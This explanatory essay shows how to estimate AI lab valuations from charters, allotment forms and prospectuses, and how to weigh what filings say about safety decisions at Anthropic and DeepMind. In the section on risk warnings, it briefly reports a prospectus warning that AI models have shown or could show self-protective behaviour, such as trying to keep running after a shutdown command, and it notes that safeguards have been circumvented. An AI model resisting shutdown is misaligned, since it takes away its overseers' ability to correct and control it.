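Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024), from a company that tracks private shares, lists the price and authorized shares of each series. Multiplying them gives a ceiling to compare with the sums Anthropic announced:

| Round | Price | Authorized shares | Most it could raise | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $2.5656 | 48.6m | $124.6m | $124m |
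| Series B, 2022 | $11.2261 | 87.4m | $981.5m | $580m |
| Series C, 2023 | $11.2261 | 39.8m | $446.3m | $450m |

The method works almost perfectly for Series A. For Series C, the announced sum is slightly above the supposed maximum, probably because Anthropic rounded it up.

The Series B estimate is about $400 million above the announced amount. Anthropic may never have issued some of the shares, or it may have sold more of them after the announcement, since a series can stay open for months. Google first signed its side letter with Anthropic in October 2022, and the press reported in early 2023 that it had invested between $300 million and $400 million. If Google bought Series B shares, its investment would account for most or all of the difference.

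Series D, which Anthropic sold in 2023 and 2024, is a better test of the valuation. Most of its shares cost $30.0045, but one small group, D-2, cost $27.0041, 10% less. Notes often convert into shares at a discount like this, so D-2 probably came from notes.

The charter authorized 760 million shares of common stock and about 361 million preferred shares across all the series. A company must authorize enough common stock for all its preferred stock to convert, so the 760 million common shares are the ceiling for the whole company. At $30.0045 a share, they give a valuation of at most $22.8 billion. Adding the preferred shares to the total would count them twice and give $33.6 billion.

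Notice puts the post-money valuation at $18.1 billion, and press reports in early 2024 put it at $18.4 billion, so the ceiling was about a quarter too high. At $30.0045 a share, $18.1 billion implies about 603 million shares, which means about 157 million of the authorized common shares were spare.

The preferred shares alone, if Anthropic had issued all of them, were worth $10.8 billion at the new price. An outsider with only the charter could therefore have estimated the valuation only as between $10.8 billion and $22.8 billion, depending on how many common shares and options the founders and employees held. Delaware doesn't publish that number. Data from Notice doesn't solve the problem either, because Notice lists every authorized preferred share as outstanding, which looks like an assumption.

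The charter is much more useful for checking a reported valuation than for estimating one. If a newspaper had reported a valuation of $30 billion in early 2024, a reader could have used the charter to show that this was impossible at the Series D price.

### Using UK allotment forms

The share count is easier to find at Companies House. Since 2009 UK companies have not had to set a limit on their share capital, so many have no authorized number of shares. A company that issues shares must file a return of allotment, form SH01, within a month. The form lists the class and number of new shares and the amount paid for each. It also includes a "statement of capital", which gives the total number of shares of each class after the issue.

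Larch's form after Birch's investment would show 25 million preferred shares at £4 and a total of 125 million shares. Multiplying the price by the total gives £500 million. The other £60 million of the headline valuation comes from employees' options, which don't appear on the form. Companies that report their options in full do so in the notes to their annual accounts, often many months later.

A few details can make the estimate wrong. A round may close in stages, each with its own form, so the money raised is the sum across those forms, while the share count is the total on the last one. If investors pay with something other than cash, such as shares in another company, the share price depends on how the directors valued that payment. If the company splits its shares, it reports the change on a different form, SH02.

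The method also needs a price that an outside investor agreed to pay. DeepMind's large allotment in October 2019, at 10 pence a share, stayed within the Alphabet group. Alphabet could have set the price at 1 penny or £10 without changing what DeepMind was worth, so multiplying that price by the share count would not give a valuation. DeepMind's allotments before Google bought it in January 2014 are more useful because it was then raising money from outside investors.

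### Reconciling the figures for Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's prospectus gives full share counts against which the method can be tested. The first evidence came from the 846.8 million Class N shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg described these shares as about 5% of the company. If they are exactly 5%, Anthropic has 16.9 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion at the $83 offer price. But "about 5%" could mean anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, which allows between 15.4 billion and 18.8 billion shares and a valuation between $1.28 trillion and $1.56 trillion.

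Press reports of the listing differed by even more. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, cited a Financial Times figure of $1.49 trillion at the offer price. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, at $97.17. At that price, The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave $1.3 trillion and Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gave $1.27 trillion.

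Dividing each valuation by the share price shows what happened:

| Reported value | Share price | Implied number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49tn | $83.00 | 17.95bn |
| $1.75tn | $97.17 | 18.0bn |
| $1.3tn | $97.17 | 13.4bn |
| $1.27tn | $97.17 | 13.1bn |

The reports used two different share counts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), the small site Bot Mutiny's analysis of the second amendment to the prospectus, quotes the 13,086,672,593 shares that Anthropic then expected to have outstanding after the offering. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, adds that this count includes the shares for the private sale to partners such as Google. At $97.17 each, all the shares together are worth $1.27 trillion, which matches Cameron's figure.

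That count was already out of date by the first day of trading. When Anthropic filed the second amendment on 10 November, it planned to sell 801 million new shares. It raised this to 956 million when it set the price (Anthropic, 2026), and the banks managing the sale then bought another 147 million. But the partners had agreed to spend $26 billion rather than buy a fixed number of shares, so they got fewer at the higher price. If the November count assumed the middle of the price range, $74, the partners received about 38 million fewer shares than it allowed for.

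| | Shares (millions) |
|---|---|
| Expected to be outstanding, 10 November | 13,087 |
| Extra shares sold by Anthropic | +302 |
| Fewer shares in the private sale | −38 |
| **Estimated outstanding after closing** | **13,351** |
| Employees' options | +1,774 |
| Restricted stock units | +1,074 |
| **Total with options and units** | **16,199** |

Restricted stock units are promises to give employees shares once they meet certain conditions, such as staying at the company for a set time. Multiplying the estimated 13.35 billion outstanding shares by the first-day closing price gives a value of $1.30 trillion, the same as Bhuiyan's figure. The final prospectus should contain the exact share count, and the cover of each later quarterly report will give an updated count.

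The higher valuations are fully diluted. Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) said so about the $1.4 trillion figure at the top of the original price range. That figure also implies about 18 billion shares, but the options and units in the table bring the total to only 16.2 billion. The other 1.8 billion shares, worth about $150 billion at the offer price, are not in Bot Mutiny's list.

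They may be shares Anthropic has set aside for future employee awards, which some analysts include in a fully diluted count. They may also be further stock units, since Bot Mutiny's wording covers only "certain" ones. The news reports don't break down their totals, so the difference remains unexplained.

The benefit fund's "5%" must also refer to a diluted count. Its 846.8 million shares are 6.3% of the shares outstanding after the listing, but 5.2% of the total including options and units, and 4.7% of 18 billion shares. The 14.6% and 13.4% that Zinner gives for Amazon and Google are percentages of outstanding shares, so comparing them with the fund's 5% would make the fund look smaller than it is.

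Both counts are valid. A listed company's market value usually means the value of its outstanding shares at the market price. The fully diluted count is better for comparing the listing with Anthropic's private rounds, because private valuations normally include options. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose from $965 billion in May to $1.49 trillion at the offer price. Comparing $965 billion with the value of the outstanding shares alone, $1.11 trillion, would miss most of the increase.

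Comparing valuations that use different share counts is a mistake. Cameron reported that Anthropic's valuation briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day and "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close", an apparent fall of more than a third. The shares fell only 13% from their opening price of $111.50 to the close. Most of the apparent fall came from a change in the share count. The $2 trillion figure corresponds to 18 billion shares at the opening price, while the $1.27 trillion figure excludes options and other potential shares.

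Counting each option as a full share also overstates the value a little, because employees must pay to exercise them. Anthropic's options had an average exercise price of $2.91, according to Cameron, so exercising all of them would bring in about $5 billion. At $83 a share, that money would buy back 62 million of the 1.77 billion new shares. The adjustment matters more at a company whose employees received their options recently, at close to the current share price.

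### Why the newest price overstates a private company's value

The formula values every share at the price of the newest preferred stock. Before a public listing, this usually overstates the company's value, because the newest investors also paid for protections that other shareholders lack, such as the right to be paid first in a sale.

Suppose Larch has no options and is equally likely to sell for £100 million or £583 million. Birch would take back most of its money in the bad sale and convert to common stock in the good one:

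| | Sale for £100m | Sale for £583m | Average | Average per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | £83.3m | £116.7m | £100.0m | £4.00 |
| Ash | £16.7m | £93.3m | £55.0m | £2.75 |
| Harbour | Nothing | £373.3m | £186.7m | £2.33 |
| All shares | £100.0m | £583.3m | £341.7m | £2.73 |

Ignoring interest, £4 is a fair price for Birch's shares because Birch gets back £100 million on average. But Harbour's common shares are worth only £2.33 each. Pricing every share at £4 gives a headline valuation of £500 million, 46% more than Larch's average value of £342 million.

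*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) measured this effect at 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It took the terms of each share class from the companies' legal filings, mainly charters. An earlier version, which covered 116 companies, also used commercial databases of venture funding and included only companies founded after 1994 that had raised money after 2004 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

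Their model extends the Larch example to a range of possible outcomes and calculates what each class of shares would receive in each one, with the same mathematics that traders use to price options. It then finds the company value at which the newest investors' shares are worth exactly what they paid. Shares in the other classes have weaker rights, so the model values them lower.

Reported valuations averaged 48% above the model's fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion and lost their unicorn status. In the earlier version, 53 of 116 did, so the result didn't depend much on which companies were in the sample.

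Some investors had much stronger rights than a refund in a sale. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 15% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return if the company listed, 24% had let them block a listing at a low price, and 30% had put them ahead of all other investors. A guarantee can greatly distort the headline valuation. In 2014 the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46, which valued it at about $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share in a listing. It went public the next year at a pre-offering value of $2.66 billion.

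The study doesn't show that investors in these companies overpaid, because its model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares. It therefore can't detect a boom in which everyone pays too much. The results also depend on assumptions about how uncertain a company's future is and how soon it will be sold or listed. If a company is almost sure to sell for more than its headline valuation, that valuation needs very little correction, because investors would almost never use their protections.

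Anthropic's $965 billion valuation probably needed a smaller correction than the study's average, because its investors had only a simple right to get their money back and no series of preferred stock ranked ahead of another. Its common shares were still worth somewhat less than the headline price, but the published terms alone don't show how much. The listing removed this problem by converting the preferred stock into common stock.

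### Common errors

A stock split replaces each share with several cheaper ones, so a price from before a split can't be used with a share count from after it. Anthropic's May 2026 price was $589.01, which at a $965 billion valuation implies about 1.64 billion shares. The fully diluted count just before the offering was about ten times that, so Anthropic probably split its stock ten for one. If so, the May price was equivalent to $58.90 per current share, and the $83 offer price was 41% higher. Multiplying the unadjusted $589.01 by the 13.35 billion shares outstanding after the listing would value Anthropic at nearly $8 trillion. The charter amendment that carried out the split should state the ratio. Class T's reverse split in September 2026 had a separate ratio that doesn't apply to the other classes.

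Companies often divide one round into several sub-series with different prices, so a search can overlook part of the round. Forge lists 70.1 million shares of Anthropic's Series H-1 at $589.01, which comes to $41.3 billion, but Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion. Counting only H-1 would miss more than a third of the money.

The authorized total for Anthropic's common stock in 2024 overstated the company's valuation by about a quarter because it included unissued shares. If no fully diluted count is available, reporting the charter-based figure as "at most $22.8 billion" is more accurate than calling it an estimate. A Form D can help show how much money was raised, because it lists the amount sold so far.

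An estimate based on share filings can miss convertible notes, which are debt until they convert and so may not appear in any share count. Notice gives no share price or number of shares for the $4 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2024, because Amazon provided that money in exchange for notes. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found $8 billion of these notes in Amazon's quarterly report, so an investor's filings are a good place to look when the company is still private.

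Adding the notes at the amount Amazon lent would not fix the count, because they can convert to shares at prices far below the current one. Amazon's stake, including the shares from its notes, was worth about $160 billion at the offer price. A large accounting loss can indicate that such notes exist. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of how it accounted for the notes.

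**Using an outdated amendment.** Anthropic's filing of 10 November offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, including shares sold by existing stockholders. According to Anthropic, the final total was 1,127 million shares at $83. Some figures in the press never appeared in a filing. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that on 9 November an Anthropic representative emailed banks a version with about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then told them the pricing figures were wrong. An estimate should therefore give the date of the filing it uses as well as the share count.

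## Judging what filings show about safety decisions

People often cite a lab's filings as evidence about AI safety. Their conclusions can be true, but they usually depend on several inferences, any of which can be wrong. For example, people may take a fall in DeepMind's costs as a cut to careful research, or the long list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus as proof that the company takes danger seriously.

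### A four-part test

1. What exactly did the company write, and about which legal entity and period?
2. What follows from that without further assumptions?
3. What else could explain the same words or numbers?
4. Which other record would help to decide between the explanations?

Suppose Larch Labs, the invented AI company, reports that its research costs fell from £12 million to £9 million, and a newspaper writes that Larch has cut safety. The accounts give a single total for research, so they show only that Larch recorded less research spending. Larch may have closed its safety team or finished an expensive training run, or its parent may have stopped charging it for computers. A staff list by team would help settle the question, but next year's accounts probably wouldn't, because they would also give only a single total.

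### DeepMind's merger with Google Brain

DeepMind described the 2023 merger of its teams with Google Brain in two sentences of its accounts for 2024. It wrote that the purpose was "to accelerate progress" in AI, and that this "internal alignment of priorities" had "no impact on the operations of the company".

The statement about the merger concerns DeepMind Technologies Limited, whose business is selling research to other Alphabet companies. It implies only that the company kept doing so, not that the merger left DeepMind's research, including its safety research, unchanged. Other Alphabet companies employ the researchers, so Google could give them new managers and projects without changing DeepMind's legal position. The phrase "alignment of priorities" even suggests that some priorities did change.

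The figures don't settle the question either. DeepMind's turnover rose by 41% in 2023 and its staff and related costs by 39%, which is consistent with it taking on people or work from Google Brain. But turnover fell in 2024, and both figures depend on how Alphabet's companies charge each other. Google's announcements, staff memos and the subjects of the lab's research papers before and after the merger would be better evidence.

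The directors also wrote in July 2025 that they expected no changes in the company's business. About a year later, Google replaced the head of the lab. This doesn't contradict the directors' statement, because DeepMind can sell research to Alphabet whoever runs the lab.

DeepMind's list of principal risks is similarly narrow. It covers a competitive and fast-changing market, new laws, and the group's ability to attract talent, but not the risk that DeepMind's AI might hurt someone. This omission is poor evidence that the directors are unconcerned. UK law requires companies to disclose the main risks to the company, and DeepMind's customers are other Alphabet companies, which release the products and would probably face most of the lawsuits. Google DeepMind publishes its rules on dangerous capabilities separately, in its Frontier Safety Framework, and could tighten or abandon them without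 changing the accounts.

Even a specific number can be hard to connect to safety. DeepMind's academic donations and sponsorships fell from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024. Some of that money may have supported outside safety research, but the directors' report gives only the totals. Announcements by the universities that received the money would show more.

### What a parent's subsidy implies

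People draw on the same DeepMind accounts to argue either that Alphabet's money shields the lab's research from commercial pressure or that depending on Alphabet exposes the lab to its parent's priorities.

The argument that Alphabet shielded DeepMind from commercial pressure is strongest for 2017 to 2019. DeepMind earned far less than it spent in those years, and Alphabet later waived the loans that had covered the difference. An independent lab with such losses would have needed new investors or customers, and might have released a product before it was ready. DeepMind could spend years on problems with no obvious buyer, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Since 2020 the fees it earns have exceeded its costs, and its income doesn't depend directly on how well any product sells.

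DeepMind is arguably exposed to pressure from Alphabet, whose companies pay the fees it earns, employ its researchers and control who sits on its board. A lab with many customers can risk disappointing one of them, but DeepMind has no others to rely on. If Alphabet wants a model sooner, DeepMind has little formal power to refuse.

The losses and fees fit both claims, because they show how much Alphabet paid but not what it asked for in return. Both claims can be true, since DeepMind may have to satisfy Alphabet but not outside customers. The effect of the subsidy then depends on how much pressure Alphabet is under. Google could be patient while few companies threatened its search business. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had good reason to hurry, and Alphabet probably passed that pressure on to the lab it was funding. DeepMind's explanation that the merger was meant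 "to accelerate progress" fits this view, though it is only one phrase.

A lab free from commercial pressure is not necessarily safer. Its researchers might use their freedom for riskier work, and a parent company with a reputation to protect might be more cautious than its lab. The best test would be a case where DeepMind and Google disagreed, such as a model that DeepMind wanted to hold back and Google released, or the reverse. DeepMind's service agreements might show who has the final say. The founders' failed bid for independence is good evidence of a disagreement, but it concerned control of the lab, not a particular release.

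### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic has no parent, so any commercial pressure comes from its customers, investors and suppliers. The first amendment to its prospectus, filed on 2 November 2026, added results for the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the main figures:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
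|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Operating profit (loss) | $974m | ($567m) |

Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing used under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The quarterly figures are unaudited.

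The amendment also gave a total of about $895.4 billion for Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, including contracts signed after the quarter ended. Nearly all of them are for computing and infrastructure. The October version had left this total blank, so early readers added up the parts themselves. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, put the total at more than $530 billion, while Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion.

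At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take about 53 quarters, or 13 years, to earn $895.4 billion in revenue. It needs very large revenues for many years to meet obligations of that size. Whether those obligations rule out delaying a model for safety reasons depends on growth, the payment schedule and cash.

The thirteen-year estimate assumes no growth, but Anthropic's revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year. If it grew by 10% a quarter, the total earned would pass $895.4 billion in under five years. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, it would take less than two. Neither rate is a safe forecast, since growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic also has to pay for much besides computing.

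The payment schedule matters just as much. Rijo says the payments run over about two decades, while Huxiu gives eight to ten years for the contracts it counted. The table spreads the full $895.4 billion evenly over ten years and then over twenty. The last column gives the revenue at which computing would take 48% of sales, the share Huxiu reports for the first half of 2026.

| Payment period | Average payment per quarter | As a share of third-quarter revenue | Quarterly revenue needed |
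|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $22.4bn | 132% | $46.6bn |
| 20 years | $11.2bn | 66% | $23.3bn |

If the payments were spread evenly over twenty years, another quarter of growth like the last would bring Anthropic to the required revenue. If they were spread over ten, revenue would have to rise to almost three times its third-quarter level. The real payments are unlikely to be even, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts. Readers can check the notes to its accounts, where US rules require a company to list its lease payments for each of the next five years, excluding leases that haven't started.

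Anthropic also had $131.65 billion in cash and total liabilities of $117.47 billion in the October filing, according to Huxiu. The liabilities included convertible notes that became shares at the listing. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in the offering and $26 billion in a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). With the cash, that makes about $239 billion, or more than a quarter of the commitments, before any later spending and without the proceeds from the extra shares that the banks bought.

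If Anthropic held back its new models for three months and its revenue stayed at $17.0 billion for a quarter instead of growing by another 47%, it would lose about $7.9 billion in sales, or 3% of that cash. The commitments therefore don't make a single delay unaffordable. Repeated delays would be much harder to afford, especially if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

Conditions in the financing contracts could make a safety delay more expensive. According to Rijo's earlier article on the exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to undisclosed revenue targets. If a delay caused Anthropic to miss one of them, the company might lose access to far more money than it lost in sales.

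The long-term contracts may, however, relieve some of the pressure. The third-quarter loss came partly from a shortage of cheaper computing, and when computing is scarce, safety researchers have to compete for it with paying customers. More capacity could ease that competition, but only Anthropic's internal allocation would show whether safety research got any of it.

### Risk warnings and actual decisions

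Anthropic's prospectus has an exceptionally long risk section. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words in it, compared with 50,400 in the risk section of the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 in Meta's. But length is weak evidence of concern about AI, because most of the section covers ordinary business matters. By Huxiu's count, only nine of the risk factors are about safety.

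The State of AI, a small website, argues that these warnings deserve more weight than the company's earlier public statements. Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk for years, and doing so helped its brand. In a prospectus, it makes legal representations to potential investors and can be liable if those representations are misleading.

Liability makes a false statement of fact less likely, but it also encourages companies to warn about everything, because leaving out an important risk can lead to a lawsuit and adding a warning has very little downside. A company deeply worried about catastrophe might therefore publish text very similar to that of a company that just has careful lawyers.

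The wording helps to separate warnings from facts. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a US appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Lawyers therefore have a reason to use the past tense when something has occurred. Anthropic's prospectus contains several kinds of statement:

| What Anthropic wrote | Kind of statement | What it supports |
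|---|---|---|
| AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Warning | Anthropic considered the risk important enough to disclose |
| Its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Admission | Someone has got past them, though not how often or with what result |
| Its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research" | Current practice | Anthropic has chosen to rely on AI for some safety work |
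| It expects to keep speaking out on AI policy | Intention | A plan that its later conduct can confirm |
| It held back its most capable model | Past decision | A delay, but not what it cost |

The first and third of these come from *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), and the second comes from *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026). The fourth is from *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the last is from the founders' letter.

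Some sentences in filings don't separate what has happened from what could happen. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), Anthropic warned that AI models, including its own, have shown or could show self-protective behaviour, such as trying to keep running after a shutdown command. It didn't identify a model, an incident or a test, so a reader can't tell which behaviours have occurred. The technical reports that Anthropic publishes with its models are a better source.

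A prospectus can also understate what a company's leaders believe. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about existential risk, but Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. The existing one is written for investors and covers harm to outsiders mainly as a possible cost to shareholders, so the omission of a danger doesn't mean that Anthropic has ignored it.

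### Safety costs, delays and competitors

Anthropic told investors that commercial goals and competitive pressure play a part in its safety decisions, EconoTimes reports. This disclosure is consistent with a public benefit corporation's duty to balance several interests, and it means that nobody can cite the prospectus as a promise to always put safety first.

The founders' letter describes delaying a model despite losing revenue and competitive position. This probably refers to Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, as the personal blog Tech Trenches recounts. Customers and competitors could see that the model was not on general sale, so the delay is well supported. Anthropic's reason is harder to check. It cited safeguards, but it may also have lacked the computers to serve a large model to everyone. Knowing when the model was ready, and what the test results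 and available computing were at that time, would help separate the two explanations.

The prospectus gives less reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. If it believes this, it has a strong reason not to pause by itself.

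Anthropic's safety policy has moved in the same direction. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous models, the company promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Tech Trenches reports that version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic now publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" instead and grades itself on the goals in them.

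Anthropic removed the promise about three months before it submitted its confidential draft prospectus. The timing is consistent with a wish to reassure investors but doesn't establish that motive. Anthropic may equally have decided that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. Board minutes and earlier drafts of the policy could help show why Anthropic made the change, but neither is public.

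The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Its appendix "Commitments Related to Competitors", not the prospectus, is the place to check what Anthropic has promised to do when a rival goes ahead with a dangerous model. The policy's changelog makes it easier to spot a commitment that has been removed.

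### What the November amendment changed

In the amendment, Anthropic added a warning that, by its internal estimates, "we may imminently meet" this policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules.

The new sentence in Anthropic's amended prospectus is more informative than a general warning, because it names a threshold and implies that Anthropic expects to reach it soon. It appeared only a week after the first public version. The amendment alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's estimates changed in that week or its lawyers decided that it was risky to leave out something the company already expected.

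Anthropic presents AI that speeds up AI research as essential to its business, but this threshold in its safety policy makes a large enough speed-up a reason for more caution. Investors may therefore welcome a speed-up that triggers the extra rules.

The sentence is still a forecast, not a decision to slow down. Any obligation comes from the policy, which Anthropic can amend. The policy requires Anthropic to produce risk reports and has procedures for publishing them and getting outside reviews. The next reports should show whether Anthropic declared that it had met the definition and what it did in response. If Anthropic changed the definition shortly before meeting it, the changelog should show that.

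### The critical and favourable readings

Mowshowitz gives the best-developed critical reading. He argues that Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The statements on competitors support this reading, as does the loss of the pause promise, although that loss happened outside the prospectus.

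Some former supporters share the criticism. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Their disappointment is evidence that Anthropic has not met their expectations, but it doesn't by itself show which decisions changed, since those expectations may have risen as the technology became more powerful.

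The favourable reading rests on actions that hurt Anthropic. Besides delaying a model, it refused to give the US government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

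This is stronger evidence than the founders' letter because the other side in the dispute confirms the main facts. But it concerns what customers may do with a model, not whether Anthropic would hold one back while competitors released theirs. The revenue lost from government customers would help show how much the refusal cost.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) combines the two readings. It credits the company with good and costly acts, and describes its safety culture as "relatively strong" but still inadequate. The State of AI reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, similarly told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

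At the listing, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR. The evidence supports the more limited claim that Anthropic has sometimes made substantial sacrifices for safety or its principles, but has given investors little reason to expect that it would fall behind its rivals indefinitely.

### Safety spending and staff

There are no known figures for safety spending or safety staff in DeepMind's accounts or Anthropic's prospectus. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, but the figure covers the whole workforce. Press coverage of OpenAI's UK accounts likewise gives totals for staff and pay.

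The rules don't require companies to report how much they spend on safety. Companies that file with the SEC report their total research and development costs, which usually include safety research. From the 2027 financial year, a new US accounting rule will make them break down their main expense lines further by type of cost, such as employee pay, but not by purpose.

UK law comes slightly closer, because a company normally has to divide its average number of employees into categories chosen by its directors. A lab could make safety research one of them, so the staff note in the accounts of OpenAI's UK company is worth checking each year. DeepMind has no staff of its own to divide. SpaceX's prospectus, which covers the former xAI, is also worth searching for terms such as "safety research", "alignment" and "red team" (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

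A published figure would still need a definition. Suppose Larch spends £60 million a year, including £3 million on researchers who study how to keep AI under human control, £6 million on staff who block fraud and other misuse, and £5 million on computing for safety tests. Larch could truthfully report that it spends 5%, 15% or 23% of its total on safety, depending on what it counts as safety.

Headcount also becomes harder to interpret if AI models do more of the safety research, as Anthropic says its own do. A lab could then expand that work while employing fewer people, or it could cut the number of people checking the models' work and describe the change as greater efficiency. A useful disclosure would therefore have to state how much computing the lab uses for safety research and how many people review the results.
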